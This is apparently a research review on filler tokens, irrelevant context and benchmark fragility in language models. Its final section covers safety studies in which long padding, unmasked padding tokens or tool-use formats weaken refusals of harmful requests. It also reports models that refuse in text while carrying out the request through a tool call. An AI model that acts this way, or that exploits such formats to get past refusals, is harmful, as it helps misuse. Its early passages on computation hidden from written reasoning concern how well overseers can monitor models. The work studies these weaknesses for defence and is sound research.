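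The proof assigns a filler token to each gate and to each wire between gates. One layer of the network copies values along the wires, and the next computes the output of each gate, so two network layers simulate one layer of the circuit. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will find them. In a small experiment, two-layer networks with filler learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but networks without filler seemed unable to learn this.

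### Filler in large commercial models

Newer models can use filler without any special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer math problems without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems right. When the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer, it got 51% right. It got 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text.

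The results vary a great deal from model to model. These are the scores on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each:

| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
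| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

Repeating the problem adds no information, but it helped several models at least as much as counting as filler did. Counting made Gemini 3 Pro much worse. Greenblatt leaves open whether the benefit is limited to arithmetic, since even the competition problems involve a lot of it.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found similar gains in a test of 13 models. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. GPT-5.5 already scored 99.8% and 98.5% on these tasks without filler, so showing whether filler helps the strongest current models would take harder problems.

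Filler also helped Claude Opus 4.5 with a second task that it did without writing out its work. The system prompt told it to answer "N/A" instead of giving the product whenever the product was odd. It followed this rule for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler. When it gave a number, it multiplied just as accurately with filler as without. Filler didn't significantly help it follow two other rules that were more complicated.

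### What happens at the filler tokens

The best evidence about the mechanism comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which examined two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80), and another was to solve a short system of equations. On the equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on the addition task, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek and from 27% to 36% for Kimi.

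Filler changed where the models got their information. In one of DeepSeek's middle layers, the answer position gave 15.8% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, this dropped to 3% or 4%, and the filler received 13% to 18%. The filler positions attended to the question, so information reached the answer through the filler instead of directly.

The researchers then converted the residual stream into words at each filler position and layer. In the task with two facts, the first number was clearest at the first few filler tokens and the second number at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

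To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers ran an interchange intervention on questions that add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts. In the second question's run, they replaced what later tokens read from the filler with what those tokens read in the first question's run, leaving the second question itself unchanged. With 100 dots as filler, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second question. The model gave that answer 13% of the time.

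The location of the information also matters. With two facts and 50 dots, transplanting all the filler moved the other run's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable moved it up 65 places, and transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12.

These results show that the answer depends on what the model computes at the filler tokens, but the filler may not contain the whole computation. Most transplants didn't replace the answer, and the model could still read the question directly from the prompt.

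The filler doesn't seem to make the model use a different algorithm. Without filler, DeepSeek worked through the equations' intermediate values all at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers and the result in later ones. With 25 dots, the same values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye, on one task and one model, and don't claim to have measured a difference between algorithms. If they are right, filler changes the circuit by moving the work to other positions, but the steps stay much the same.

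### Filler that helps in other ways

Extra computation can't explain every effect of filler. On four-digit multiplication without worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it. Qwen3-235B still gained accuracy, even though the filler positions had no information about the question. The filler may have helped by changing how the model spread its attention, or by moving the answer further from the question.

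The choice of filler also matters more for some models than for others. For Claude Opus 4.5, nearly every kind helped. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that did the most harm on multiplication without worked examples helped the most with ten examples. When this model had to count the variables in a piece of code, a list of animals helped more than a list of Fibonacci numbers. Researchers copied the residual stream from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, and copying it in the first third of the layers recovered over 90% of the difference. So the useful effect starts early in the network, though the early layers may only lead later ones to do the right computation.

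Filler can also change the kind of output a model produces. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers with about 90% accuracy or more, depending on the setup, but lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced its accuracy to almost zero. With these lists, the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers, so its score doesn't show whether it could still multiply.

### Could the missing reasoning have moved out of sight?

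A model that writes 74% less and scores about the same might be doing the missing work without writing it down. Experiments with filler show that hidden work is possible, but hidden work probably doesn't explain the shorter traces in *Reasoning Shift*. The Shakespeare and the earlier conversation came before the problem, so the model had no information about the problem at those positions. Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question gave no benefit on their tasks. A simpler explanation for Gemini's stable score is that most of the checking it skipped would not have changed its answers.

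The results with lorem ipsum suggest that a model can use irrelevant text for extra hidden computation when the text comes after the question. But the models in these experiments had to answer without written reasoning, so the results don't show whether such text would add hidden computation, or shorten the written reasoning, when a model is free to reason at length.

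## How can a benchmark score hold steady while individual answers change?

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it stays the same if irrelevant text makes a model better at some questions and equally worse at others. This partly happened in the experiments on older Llama models, where an unrelated sentence changed far more answers than the drop in accuracy suggested. In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang looked for the same effect in much stronger models by measuring how often each model answered each question correctly with and without irrelevant text.

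### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

The irrelevant text, placed before the question, was 10,000 tokens of made-up words such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa". Zhang and colleagues built the words from random letters and threw out any real English ones, so the text almost certainly contained no hint or plausible wrong answer.

Eight models answered questions from four benchmarks. The researchers drew 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and used 190 from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without it. A model that is right in 14 of 20 attempts has an accuracy of 70% on that question. The change for question i is then

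Δ_i = accuracy on question i with the nonsense − accuracy on question i without it

Zhang and colleagues summarise these changes in three ways:

- Average change is the mean of Δ_i over all questions, which is the change in the benchmark score.
- Instability is the mean of |Δ_i|, the size of each change regardless of its direction.
- Worst-tail degradation is the mean loss among the tenth of questions that lose the most.

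Suppose a benchmark has ten questions. Adding the nonsense raises accuracy by 40 points on two of them, lowers it by 40 points on two others and leaves it the same on the remaining six. The average change is 0. Instability is (4 × 40)/10 = 16%. The worst tenth is a single question, which lost 40 points, so worst-tail degradation is 40%.

### How much of the change is luck?

Both new measures would be above zero even if the nonsense had no effect. Models choose their words partly at random, so they give different answers to the same prompt. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, its accuracy over 20 attempts will often be 40% or 60%. The difference in accuracy between two sets of 20 attempts has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25/20), or about 16 points. These random differences mostly cancel in the average change, but they add up in instability, which counts gains and losses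 alike. Chance affects worst-tail degradation even more, because the largest apparent losses are partly the result of bad luck.

This kind of randomness is large in ordinary benchmarks too. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separated the noise due to a model's varying answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, the noise from varying answers is typically larger. Zhang and colleagues compared results question by question and averaged over repeated attempts, which makes much smaller differences detectable.

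To correct for the remaining luck, they used a bootstrap, a method that simulates new experiments by resampling the data. They simulated 1,000 experiments in which the nonsense had no effect, and calculated how much instability and worst-tail degradation appeared anyway. This is the noise floor, which they subtracted from the measured values. On MMLU-Pro, the results in percentage points were:

| Model | Instability, corrected | Worst-tail degradation, measured | Noise floor | Worst-tail degradation, corrected |
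|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 | 29.9 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 5.4 | 35.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.4 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 | 27.8 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.9 | 25.8 | 8.2 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of a steady score. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 78.0% and the average change was 0.0, yet it lost about 20 points on its worst tenth of questions. Across the four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points, but its loss on the worst tenth reached 12.2%. Mistral Large 3's reached 53.2%. Both maximums came from GPQA-Diamond, where the worst tenth is only 19 questions. About half of GPT-5.5's measured loss was due to chance, compared with less than a fifth of Mistral Large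 3's.

A second method gives similar results. Zhang and colleagues picked the worst questions using half of the attempts and measured the loss on the other half, so bad luck in the first half could not inflate the result. The loss on MMLU-Pro was 12.0% for GPT-5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8% to 18.4%, and 51.8% for Mistral Large 3. These and most of the other estimates were slightly higher than those found by subtracting the noise floor, so the subtraction probably doesn't exaggerate the effect.

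The changes are also repeatable. When the researchers split each model's attempts into two halves and calculated each question's change separately in each half, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. If the changes were only luck, the correlation would be close to zero.

### Each model has its own fragile questions

The questions that change are almost unrelated from one model to another. When the nonsense hurts GPT-5.5 on a question, it is about as likely to help DeepSeek-V4-Pro or make no difference to it there as on any other question. Measurement noise can't explain this. Each model's changes were repeatable enough on MMLU-Pro that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

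Even closely related models can differ in which questions are fragile. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, the correlation between the base model and the version trained to follow instructions was 0.01. A list of fragile questions found by testing one model therefore can't be reused for another, or even for the next version of the same model.

A model's own uncertainty is a slightly better guide to which questions will change. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty on a question as s(1 − s), where s is the model's accuracy without the nonsense. This is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. In GPT-5.4, uncertainty had a correlation of 0.21 with the squared change in accuracy, which ignores direction. With this number of attempts, noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to a correlation of about 0.43. Uncertainty had almost no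 correlation with the direction of the change, so it can suggest which questions are likely to change but not whether accuracy on them will rise or fall.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Ordinary text has the same effect as nonsense. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 random real tokens, random web pages, or an earlier conversation in which it had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The earlier questions caused the most instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, which the researchers think is because they most resemble the format of the question being scored. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) reports a similar pattern for average accuracy, which fell most when the surrounding problems suggested a competing rule or operation.

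Different kinds of added text affect some of the same questions. The average correlation between the changes they caused was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. It was 0.70 in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small open model where the researchers could read each answer's probability directly, without sampling noise. This suggests that how easily an answer changes depends more on how firmly the model holds it than on what the added text says.

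Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to cause some instability and worst-tail degradation. For GPT-5.5, worst-tail degradation stopped growing at about 100 tokens, whereas for GPT-5.4 it kept growing up to 10,000. The affected questions also changed with length. In GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens and only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A developer who tests a model with a short piece of irrelevant text will therefore learn little about which answers a long document would change.

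Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from "none" to "low" sharply reduced both measures, but going from "medium" to "high" did not reduce worst-tail degradation any further in either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Telling GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning mode, to think step by step reduced its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8% to 7.6% on SimpleQA. Longer reasoning gives a model a chance to catch a calculation error, but it helps less when the model has recalled a fact wrongly.

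Shakespeare shortened the reasoning in *Reasoning Shift*, but the nonsense did not always do so. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote 20% fewer reasoning tokens with the nonsense, while GPT-5.4 wrote 10% more and GPT-5.5 wrote about the same number. Individual answers can therefore change without the model reasoning less overall.

### Better training, less stable answers

The problem might disappear as models improve. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness to changes in the prompt comes with high performance on a task, and that models are already reliable on older, easier tasks. This should hold when scores are near the maximum, because if a model gets nearly every question right by a wide margin, few answers are close enough to flipping for a prompt change to alter them.

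Below that level, performance and stability can move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues tested small open models on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, with 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text and no reasoning. These are the results for base models and for the same models after further training to act as assistants:

| Model | Accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
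| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after further training | 73.8% | 6.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, after further training | 78.5% | 8.4% | 40.7% |

Gemma gained 20 points of accuracy, and its worst-tail degradation rose by 16. In the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, instability first appeared during pretraining, as the model began to get questions right. Later, training on example conversations changed accuracy only modestly but made answers considerably less stable. The next stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers, raised both accuracy and instability.

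The training data may matter too. One Olmo 3 checkpoint had an accuracy of 25.4% and a worst-tail degradation of 17.7%. Further training on question-answering data raised accuracy to 44.9% and worst-tail degradation to 20.0%. Training the same checkpoint on mathematics and code instead raised accuracy to 43.1% and lowered worst-tail degradation to 16.1%. This is one comparison in one small model, but it suggests that developers could improve accuracy without making answers more fragile.

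### How the answers go wrong

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare right and wrong answers to the questions whose results changed most, and sort the errors into types. These included solving a different problem from the one asked, recalling a wrong fact, applying a wrong rule and miscalculating. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still often solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

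The paper's examples, all from GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, include errors that the nonsense caused and errors that it removed. One question asks for the lowest price at which a manufacturer can sell a saw without a short-term loss, given $13 in direct costs and $10 in overhead. The model added the two costs and answered $23 without the nonsense, but correctly left out the overhead and answered $13 with it. Another question asks which vowel has no vertical axis of symmetry. The model answered Z, which isn't a vowel, without the nonsense and correctly answered E with it.

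In two other examples, the nonsense made the final answer wrong. When asked which football team came second in its Champions League group, the model correctly answered Liverpool without the nonsense but answered Napoli with it. When asked for 22 / 2 + 9, it began with the wrong answer, 19, in both cases. Without the nonsense, it then worked out that 11 + 9 = 20 and corrected itself, but with the nonsense it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and stopped.

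The last example shows how little has to change. The model gave the same first answer and wrote down the same method in both responses, which diverge at a single addition, 11 + 9. The model had to get that sum right to correct itself. Four examples, one per type of error, are too few to tell whether irrelevant text tends to cause some errors and remove others.

### A small push or a different mechanism?

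A changed answer might mean that the model used a different mechanism, but it could also come from a small effect on an answer that was already uncertain. Suppose irrelevant text lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong. Accuracy would fall from 50% to 27% on a question the model got right half the time, but only from 95% to 87% on one it nearly always got right. The same interference lowers accuracy by 23 points on one question and 8 on the other, without any switch or reweighting of mechanisms.

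Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found evidence of such pushes in four small models that handle both images and text. They asked yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage after the question, and measured the margin between the two answers:

m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive margin means the model answers "yes". With the unrelated text, the margins followed a nearly straight line:

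m_with ≈ a · m_without + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about whether an object is in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so the text roughly halved every margin and then shifted it towards "no". A margin of 4 becomes 1.15 and the answer stays "yes", while a margin of 1.5 becomes −0.2 and the answer changes to "no". A "yes" changes to "no" when its original margin is below 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of 87% for "yes". As this predicts, answers with small margins changed most often.

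A score can also hold steady when answers shift in one direction. On MME, a broader set of questions about images, the unrelated text changed 9.0% of LLaVA's answers and made "yes" 7.9 points less common, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The shift towards "no" corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the straight line comes from how attention works. In their account, extra text draws some of each head's attention away from the image and the question, which shrinks the margin, and also adds its own contribution to the head's output, which shifts the margin. This is interference, and it fits the finding in *The Intrusion Pathway* that irrelevant context weakens the direct support for the right answer. But they derived this explanation from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it by intervening inside the models. A straight line in the outputs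 doesn't prove that the models' internal steps stayed the same.

The pattern in GPT-5.4 is more complicated. Zhang and colleagues simulated the nonsense lowering the log-odds of the right answer by the same amount on every question. In the simulations, the correlation between uncertainty and the squared change was between −0.02 and 0.04, whereas the real correlation was 0.21. The nonsense must therefore change the log-odds more on some questions than on others. A preference for "no", or for a particular letter in a multiple-choice test, can't be the whole explanation either, because answers also changed on SimpleQA, which has no options to choose from.

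These changes in individual answers don't require a new mechanism, but they don't rule one out. Irrelevant text could affect some answers more than others because the same mechanism is weaker for some facts, or because the model uses a different mechanism on some questions. The best place to look for a different mechanism would be among questions that a model always gets right without irrelevant text and usually gets wrong with it, since a small effect is least likely to explain those. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal states to tell which explanation is right, and most of the eight models have no public weights.

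### Do the strongest current models have the same problem?

GPT-5.5 was the most capable of OpenAI's models in the study, but the company has since released stronger ones. Its improvement over GPT-5.4 was uneven. Worst-tail degradation fell from 26.2% to 10.0% on MMLU-Pro but rose from 7.4% to 11.0% on SimpleQA.

Google researchers have tested newer models for a related weakness. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 groups of four closely related prompts, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The tasks are simple ones, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The researchers estimated how often a model would get all four prompts in a group right on four attempts each, which means 16 right answers out of 16:

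| Model | Right on a single attempt | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra got a prompt wrong, it usually got it wrong on every attempt. It answered 97.9% of prompts correctly at least once in four attempts and 97.5% correctly all four times. Its failures usually affected only one version of a task. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model always got wrong, and half from prompts that it got wrong only some of the time.

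The fragile questions in Zhang and colleagues' study differed between models, but in Kelly and colleagues' study different models often failed on the same prompts. In 83 of the 122 groups where at least two models failed, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failures. The two findings are compatible because Kelly and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Zhang and colleagues counted changed answers. Two models can both fail on an awkward picture yet change their answers to different questions when irrelevant text is added. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use.

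Other recent studies find that similar scores can hide different behaviour. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording the questions barely changed overall accuracy, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared four models whose accuracy on school arithmetic problems was within 2.8 points, but the share of problems they solved reliably differed by up to 11.1 points. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models as agents and found that some with identical scores under normal conditions had very different drops in score when the researchers disturbed their interaction with the task.

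These studies changed the wording, repeated the question or disturbed the task, and none added irrelevant text. Gupta and colleagues added it in November 2026, but they tested open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and reported average accuracy, in which gains and losses on individual questions cancel out.

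## Do refusals survive padding and changes of format?

Refusals often don't survive these changes. Long padding made one model refuse many more harmful requests and another refuse fewer, and switching from conversation to tool use lowered refusals in all eight models that one team tested. Almost all the evidence about mechanisms comes from the work on tool use, where researchers altered the models' internal states and measured the result. The padding studies show changes in behaviour and sometimes in internal states, but they don't show that one caused the other.

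### Recognising harm and refusing

Counting refusals can't show whether a model that carries out a harmful request failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead anyway.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. The paper compared internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, its internal state resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position, but those for accepted harmless requests at the second.

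A causal test supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. The model read a harmless request, then had to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding a vector for harmfulness to the internal states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding a vector for refusal generally left the answer at "No", even though that vector normally makes a model refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore refuse a request it still represents as harmless.

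Extra text or a new format could lower refusals by weakening the recognition of harm or by weakening the step from recognition to refusal.

### 200,000 tokens of padding

In a December 2025 paper, researchers padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks AI agents to use simulated tools for harmful jobs such as fraud or disinformation. For padding, they used random tokens, passages of fiction, articles on related subjects and descriptions of other tasks, placed before or after the real task. Their main results on refusals come from random tokens placed after the task.

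GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80%, but it is unclear how far. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but according to the results section the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding and more often as the padding approached its context limit.

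Both of the models that changed most were also losing the ability to do the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful ones fell by about two thirds. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. Its refusal rate at that length is a poor measure of danger, because a model that can't complete tasks is little help to a criminal. The more worrying range is from about 5,000 tokens, where Grok's refusal rate began to fall, to 50,000, where it could still do tasks, but its score on harmful tasks in that range stayed close to its score without padding.

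The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is just as hard to interpret. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A model that can no longer follow its task might reply that it can't help, and the language model that judged the conversations could count this as a refusal. But lost ability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens than with 200,000, even though its performance was worse.

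A few refusals came only after the model had called a tool, when it may already have done some harm. The share of these late refusals grew with padding, especially in Grok.

This study recorded only outputs, so it doesn't show how the models worked internally. The researchers also reached the models through commercial services, which may apply their own safety filters. Some of the padding was arguably relevant to safety, because it described other tasks, including harmful ones.

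*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* measured the behaviour of 12 models in long conversations. Obedience to rules against doing something fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while obedience to rules that required something stayed at 100%. The paper's explanation is that following a "do" rule leaves examples in the conversation that reinforce it, while following a "do not" rule leaves none.

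### Blanks that the model should never read

Batch padding tokens, the blanks that software adds to make prompts the same length, are a different case because they should have no effect. The software also passes the model an attention mask, which marks each position as real text or blank, so attention heads give the blanks no attention.

If a programmer leaves out the attention mask, a widely used software library treats padding tokens as real text. The model's attention heads can then attend to them, as they can to any other extra text. Models are normally trained with padding masked, so they don't learn to ignore it.

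Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, simulated this fault in ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put up to 128 unmasked blanks before each prompt and examined internal states, answer quality, social bias and safety.

Adding blanks changed internal states most in two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models. In several of these models, answer quality fell sharply with as few as four blanks. Asked whether it was human, the smaller Llama 2 model answered sensibly with four blanks, gave an empty response with eight and produced gibberish with sixteen. The Gemma models were largely unaffected. In most models, harmful and harmless prompts became slightly harder to tell apart using the internal states, but this didn't get steadily worse with more blanks.

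The bias and safety results cover only Llama-3.1-8B. On questions where the text didn't settle the answer, bias about age fell as the number of blanks grew, while bias about physical appearance rose up to 16 blanks and then fell. One such question described a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a taxi by phone, and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. With no blanks, the model chose the grandfather. With one or two, it correctly answered that it couldn't tell, and with 16 it chose the grandson.

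Llama-3.1-8B refused most of 200 harmful requests with fewer than 32 blanks of padding, but with 128 blanks it gave harmful responses to 77.5% of them. It was not among the models whose internal states changed most, so the average size of an internal change is a poor guide to whether refusals will survive it.

Himelstein and colleagues measured internal states but didn't intervene on them to find out which change weakened the refusals. Their result concerns a software fault, so it shouldn't be read as evidence about long documents. The remedy is to check that the software masks the padding tokens.

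### The same request with tools

The best evidence on mechanism comes from Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm and changed the surrounding instructions and available tools, but not the wording of the requests. They used eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

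In the first condition, the model answered in ordinary prose and had no tools. In the second, the system prompt described it as an autonomous agent but still gave it no tools. Next, the researchers showed it the tools it would need for the request, along with seven general ones, but told it to answer in prose. They ran this condition with two system prompts, because the standard one also encouraged the model to call tools, which conflicts with answering in prose. In the last condition, they told the model to carry out the request with the tools. These are the refusal rates:

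| Model | Conversation | Agent, no tools | Tools visible, milder prompt | Tools visible, standard prompt | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
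| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

From the first condition to the last, the refusal rate fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Calling the model an agent made little difference. Showing it the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop with the standard prompt and 23% to 62% with the milder one, even though the model was told to answer in prose.

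Refusal rates in conversation also poorly predicted which models would refuse when told to use tools. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B refused more than 94% of requests in conversation, about the same as Gemma-4-31B, but they refused far fewer than Gemma when told to use tools.

Some of the drop may come from a difference in scoring. A language model judged the answers in conversation, whereas with tools the researchers checked whether the tested model had called the function that carries out the request. A second judge agreed with the first on 67.5% to 95% of the answers it re-graded, depending on the tested model. The researchers didn't count refusals whose only stated reason was a lack of tools, but the two Llama models usually refused without giving a reason. In conversation, they also refused about 20% of harmless requests without explanation, so some of their unexplained refusals of harmful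 requests probably reflect missing tools too.

The effect also appeared outside AgentHarm. In 250 scenarios about disclosing someone's private information, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of requests in conversation and 0.4% with tools. The drop was 8 to 11 points for the Gemma models, and gpt-oss-20b's drop was small enough to be due to chance.

Models can refuse a request in text and carry it out with a tool call in the same response. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six models they tested, and still found 219 cases when the system prompt reinforced the safety rules. A team that scores only the text would record these as successful refusals.

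### Harm stays readable, but the threshold rises

Rodríguez and colleagues then asked whether the models had stopped recognising harm. At the position just before the answer, they averaged the residual stream over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the direction from the second average to the first:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A prompt's harm reading is how far its internal state extends along the direction r. The researchers calculated one direction from conversations and another from prompts with tools.

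The direction from conversations still helped separate harmful requests from harmless ones in prompts with tools. Depending on the model, a harmful request had a higher reading than a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the information about harm was still there, but its form had changed. The direction from conversations and the one from prompts with tools had a similarity of 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two estimates from separate halves of the requests in a single format had a similarity of at least 0.94.

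At the same harm reading, models also refused less often with tools than in conversation. In conversation, most models refused almost everything, including requests with low readings. With tools, they mostly complied below a certain reading and mostly refused above it. The refusal rates in the two formats differed by 43 to 98 percentage points among the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, and by less among those with the highest.

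A model's threshold is the reading at which it refuses half the time. All eight models had a higher threshold with tools than in conversation. In five of them, the threshold in conversation was below the reading of every harmful request in the test.

The tool format also lowered the readings for at least 81% of requests in every model except gpt-oss-20b. This can't explain the whole drop in refusals, because refusal rates differed even between prompts with equal readings. The internal states also moved about as far along random directions, so the shift wasn't specific to harm.

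This supports the view that tools mainly affect the step from recognising harm to refusing, but the measurement doesn't isolate recognition. Rodríguez and colleagues took it just before the answer, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found mainly a refusal signal. They couldn't separate recognition from refusal well, because most of their models complied too rarely in conversation to give a reliable direction for refusal. When they could estimate both directions, these were closely aligned. The threshold is also a pattern across requests, and nobody has changed it inside a model to test whether refusals change too.

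### Swapping the neurons

The next experiment did intervene. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and each one adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how far each neuron in four late layers pushed the stream along a harm direction calculated from both formats together:

s_j = a_j · (o_j · r)

Here a_j is the activity of neuron j and o_j is the vector it adds. Δs_j is the neuron's average push on harmful requests minus its average push on harmless ones. The researchers ranked the neurons by how much larger this difference was with tools:

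q_j = |Δs_j with tools| − |Δs_j in conversation|

The top-ranked neurons ("tool neurons") contribute more to the harm signal with tools than in conversation, and the bottom-ranked ones ("conversation neurons") contribute more in conversation.

The researchers ran a cross-ablation on harmful requests that had played no part in the ranking. They disabled one group of neurons at a time by setting it to its average activity on harmless requests, and measured how much the harm signal dropped at the last layer. They did this for each group in each format. If both formats relied on the same neurons to the same degree, it wouldn't matter which group they disabled.

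In seven of the eight models, with 800 or more neurons in each group, disabling the tool neurons did more damage to the signal with tools, and disabling the conversation neurons did more damage in conversation. Disabling either group also did more damage than disabling random neurons with similar overall contributions. With 8,000 neurons per group, the full pattern appeared in 50% to 89% of individual requests, depending on the model.

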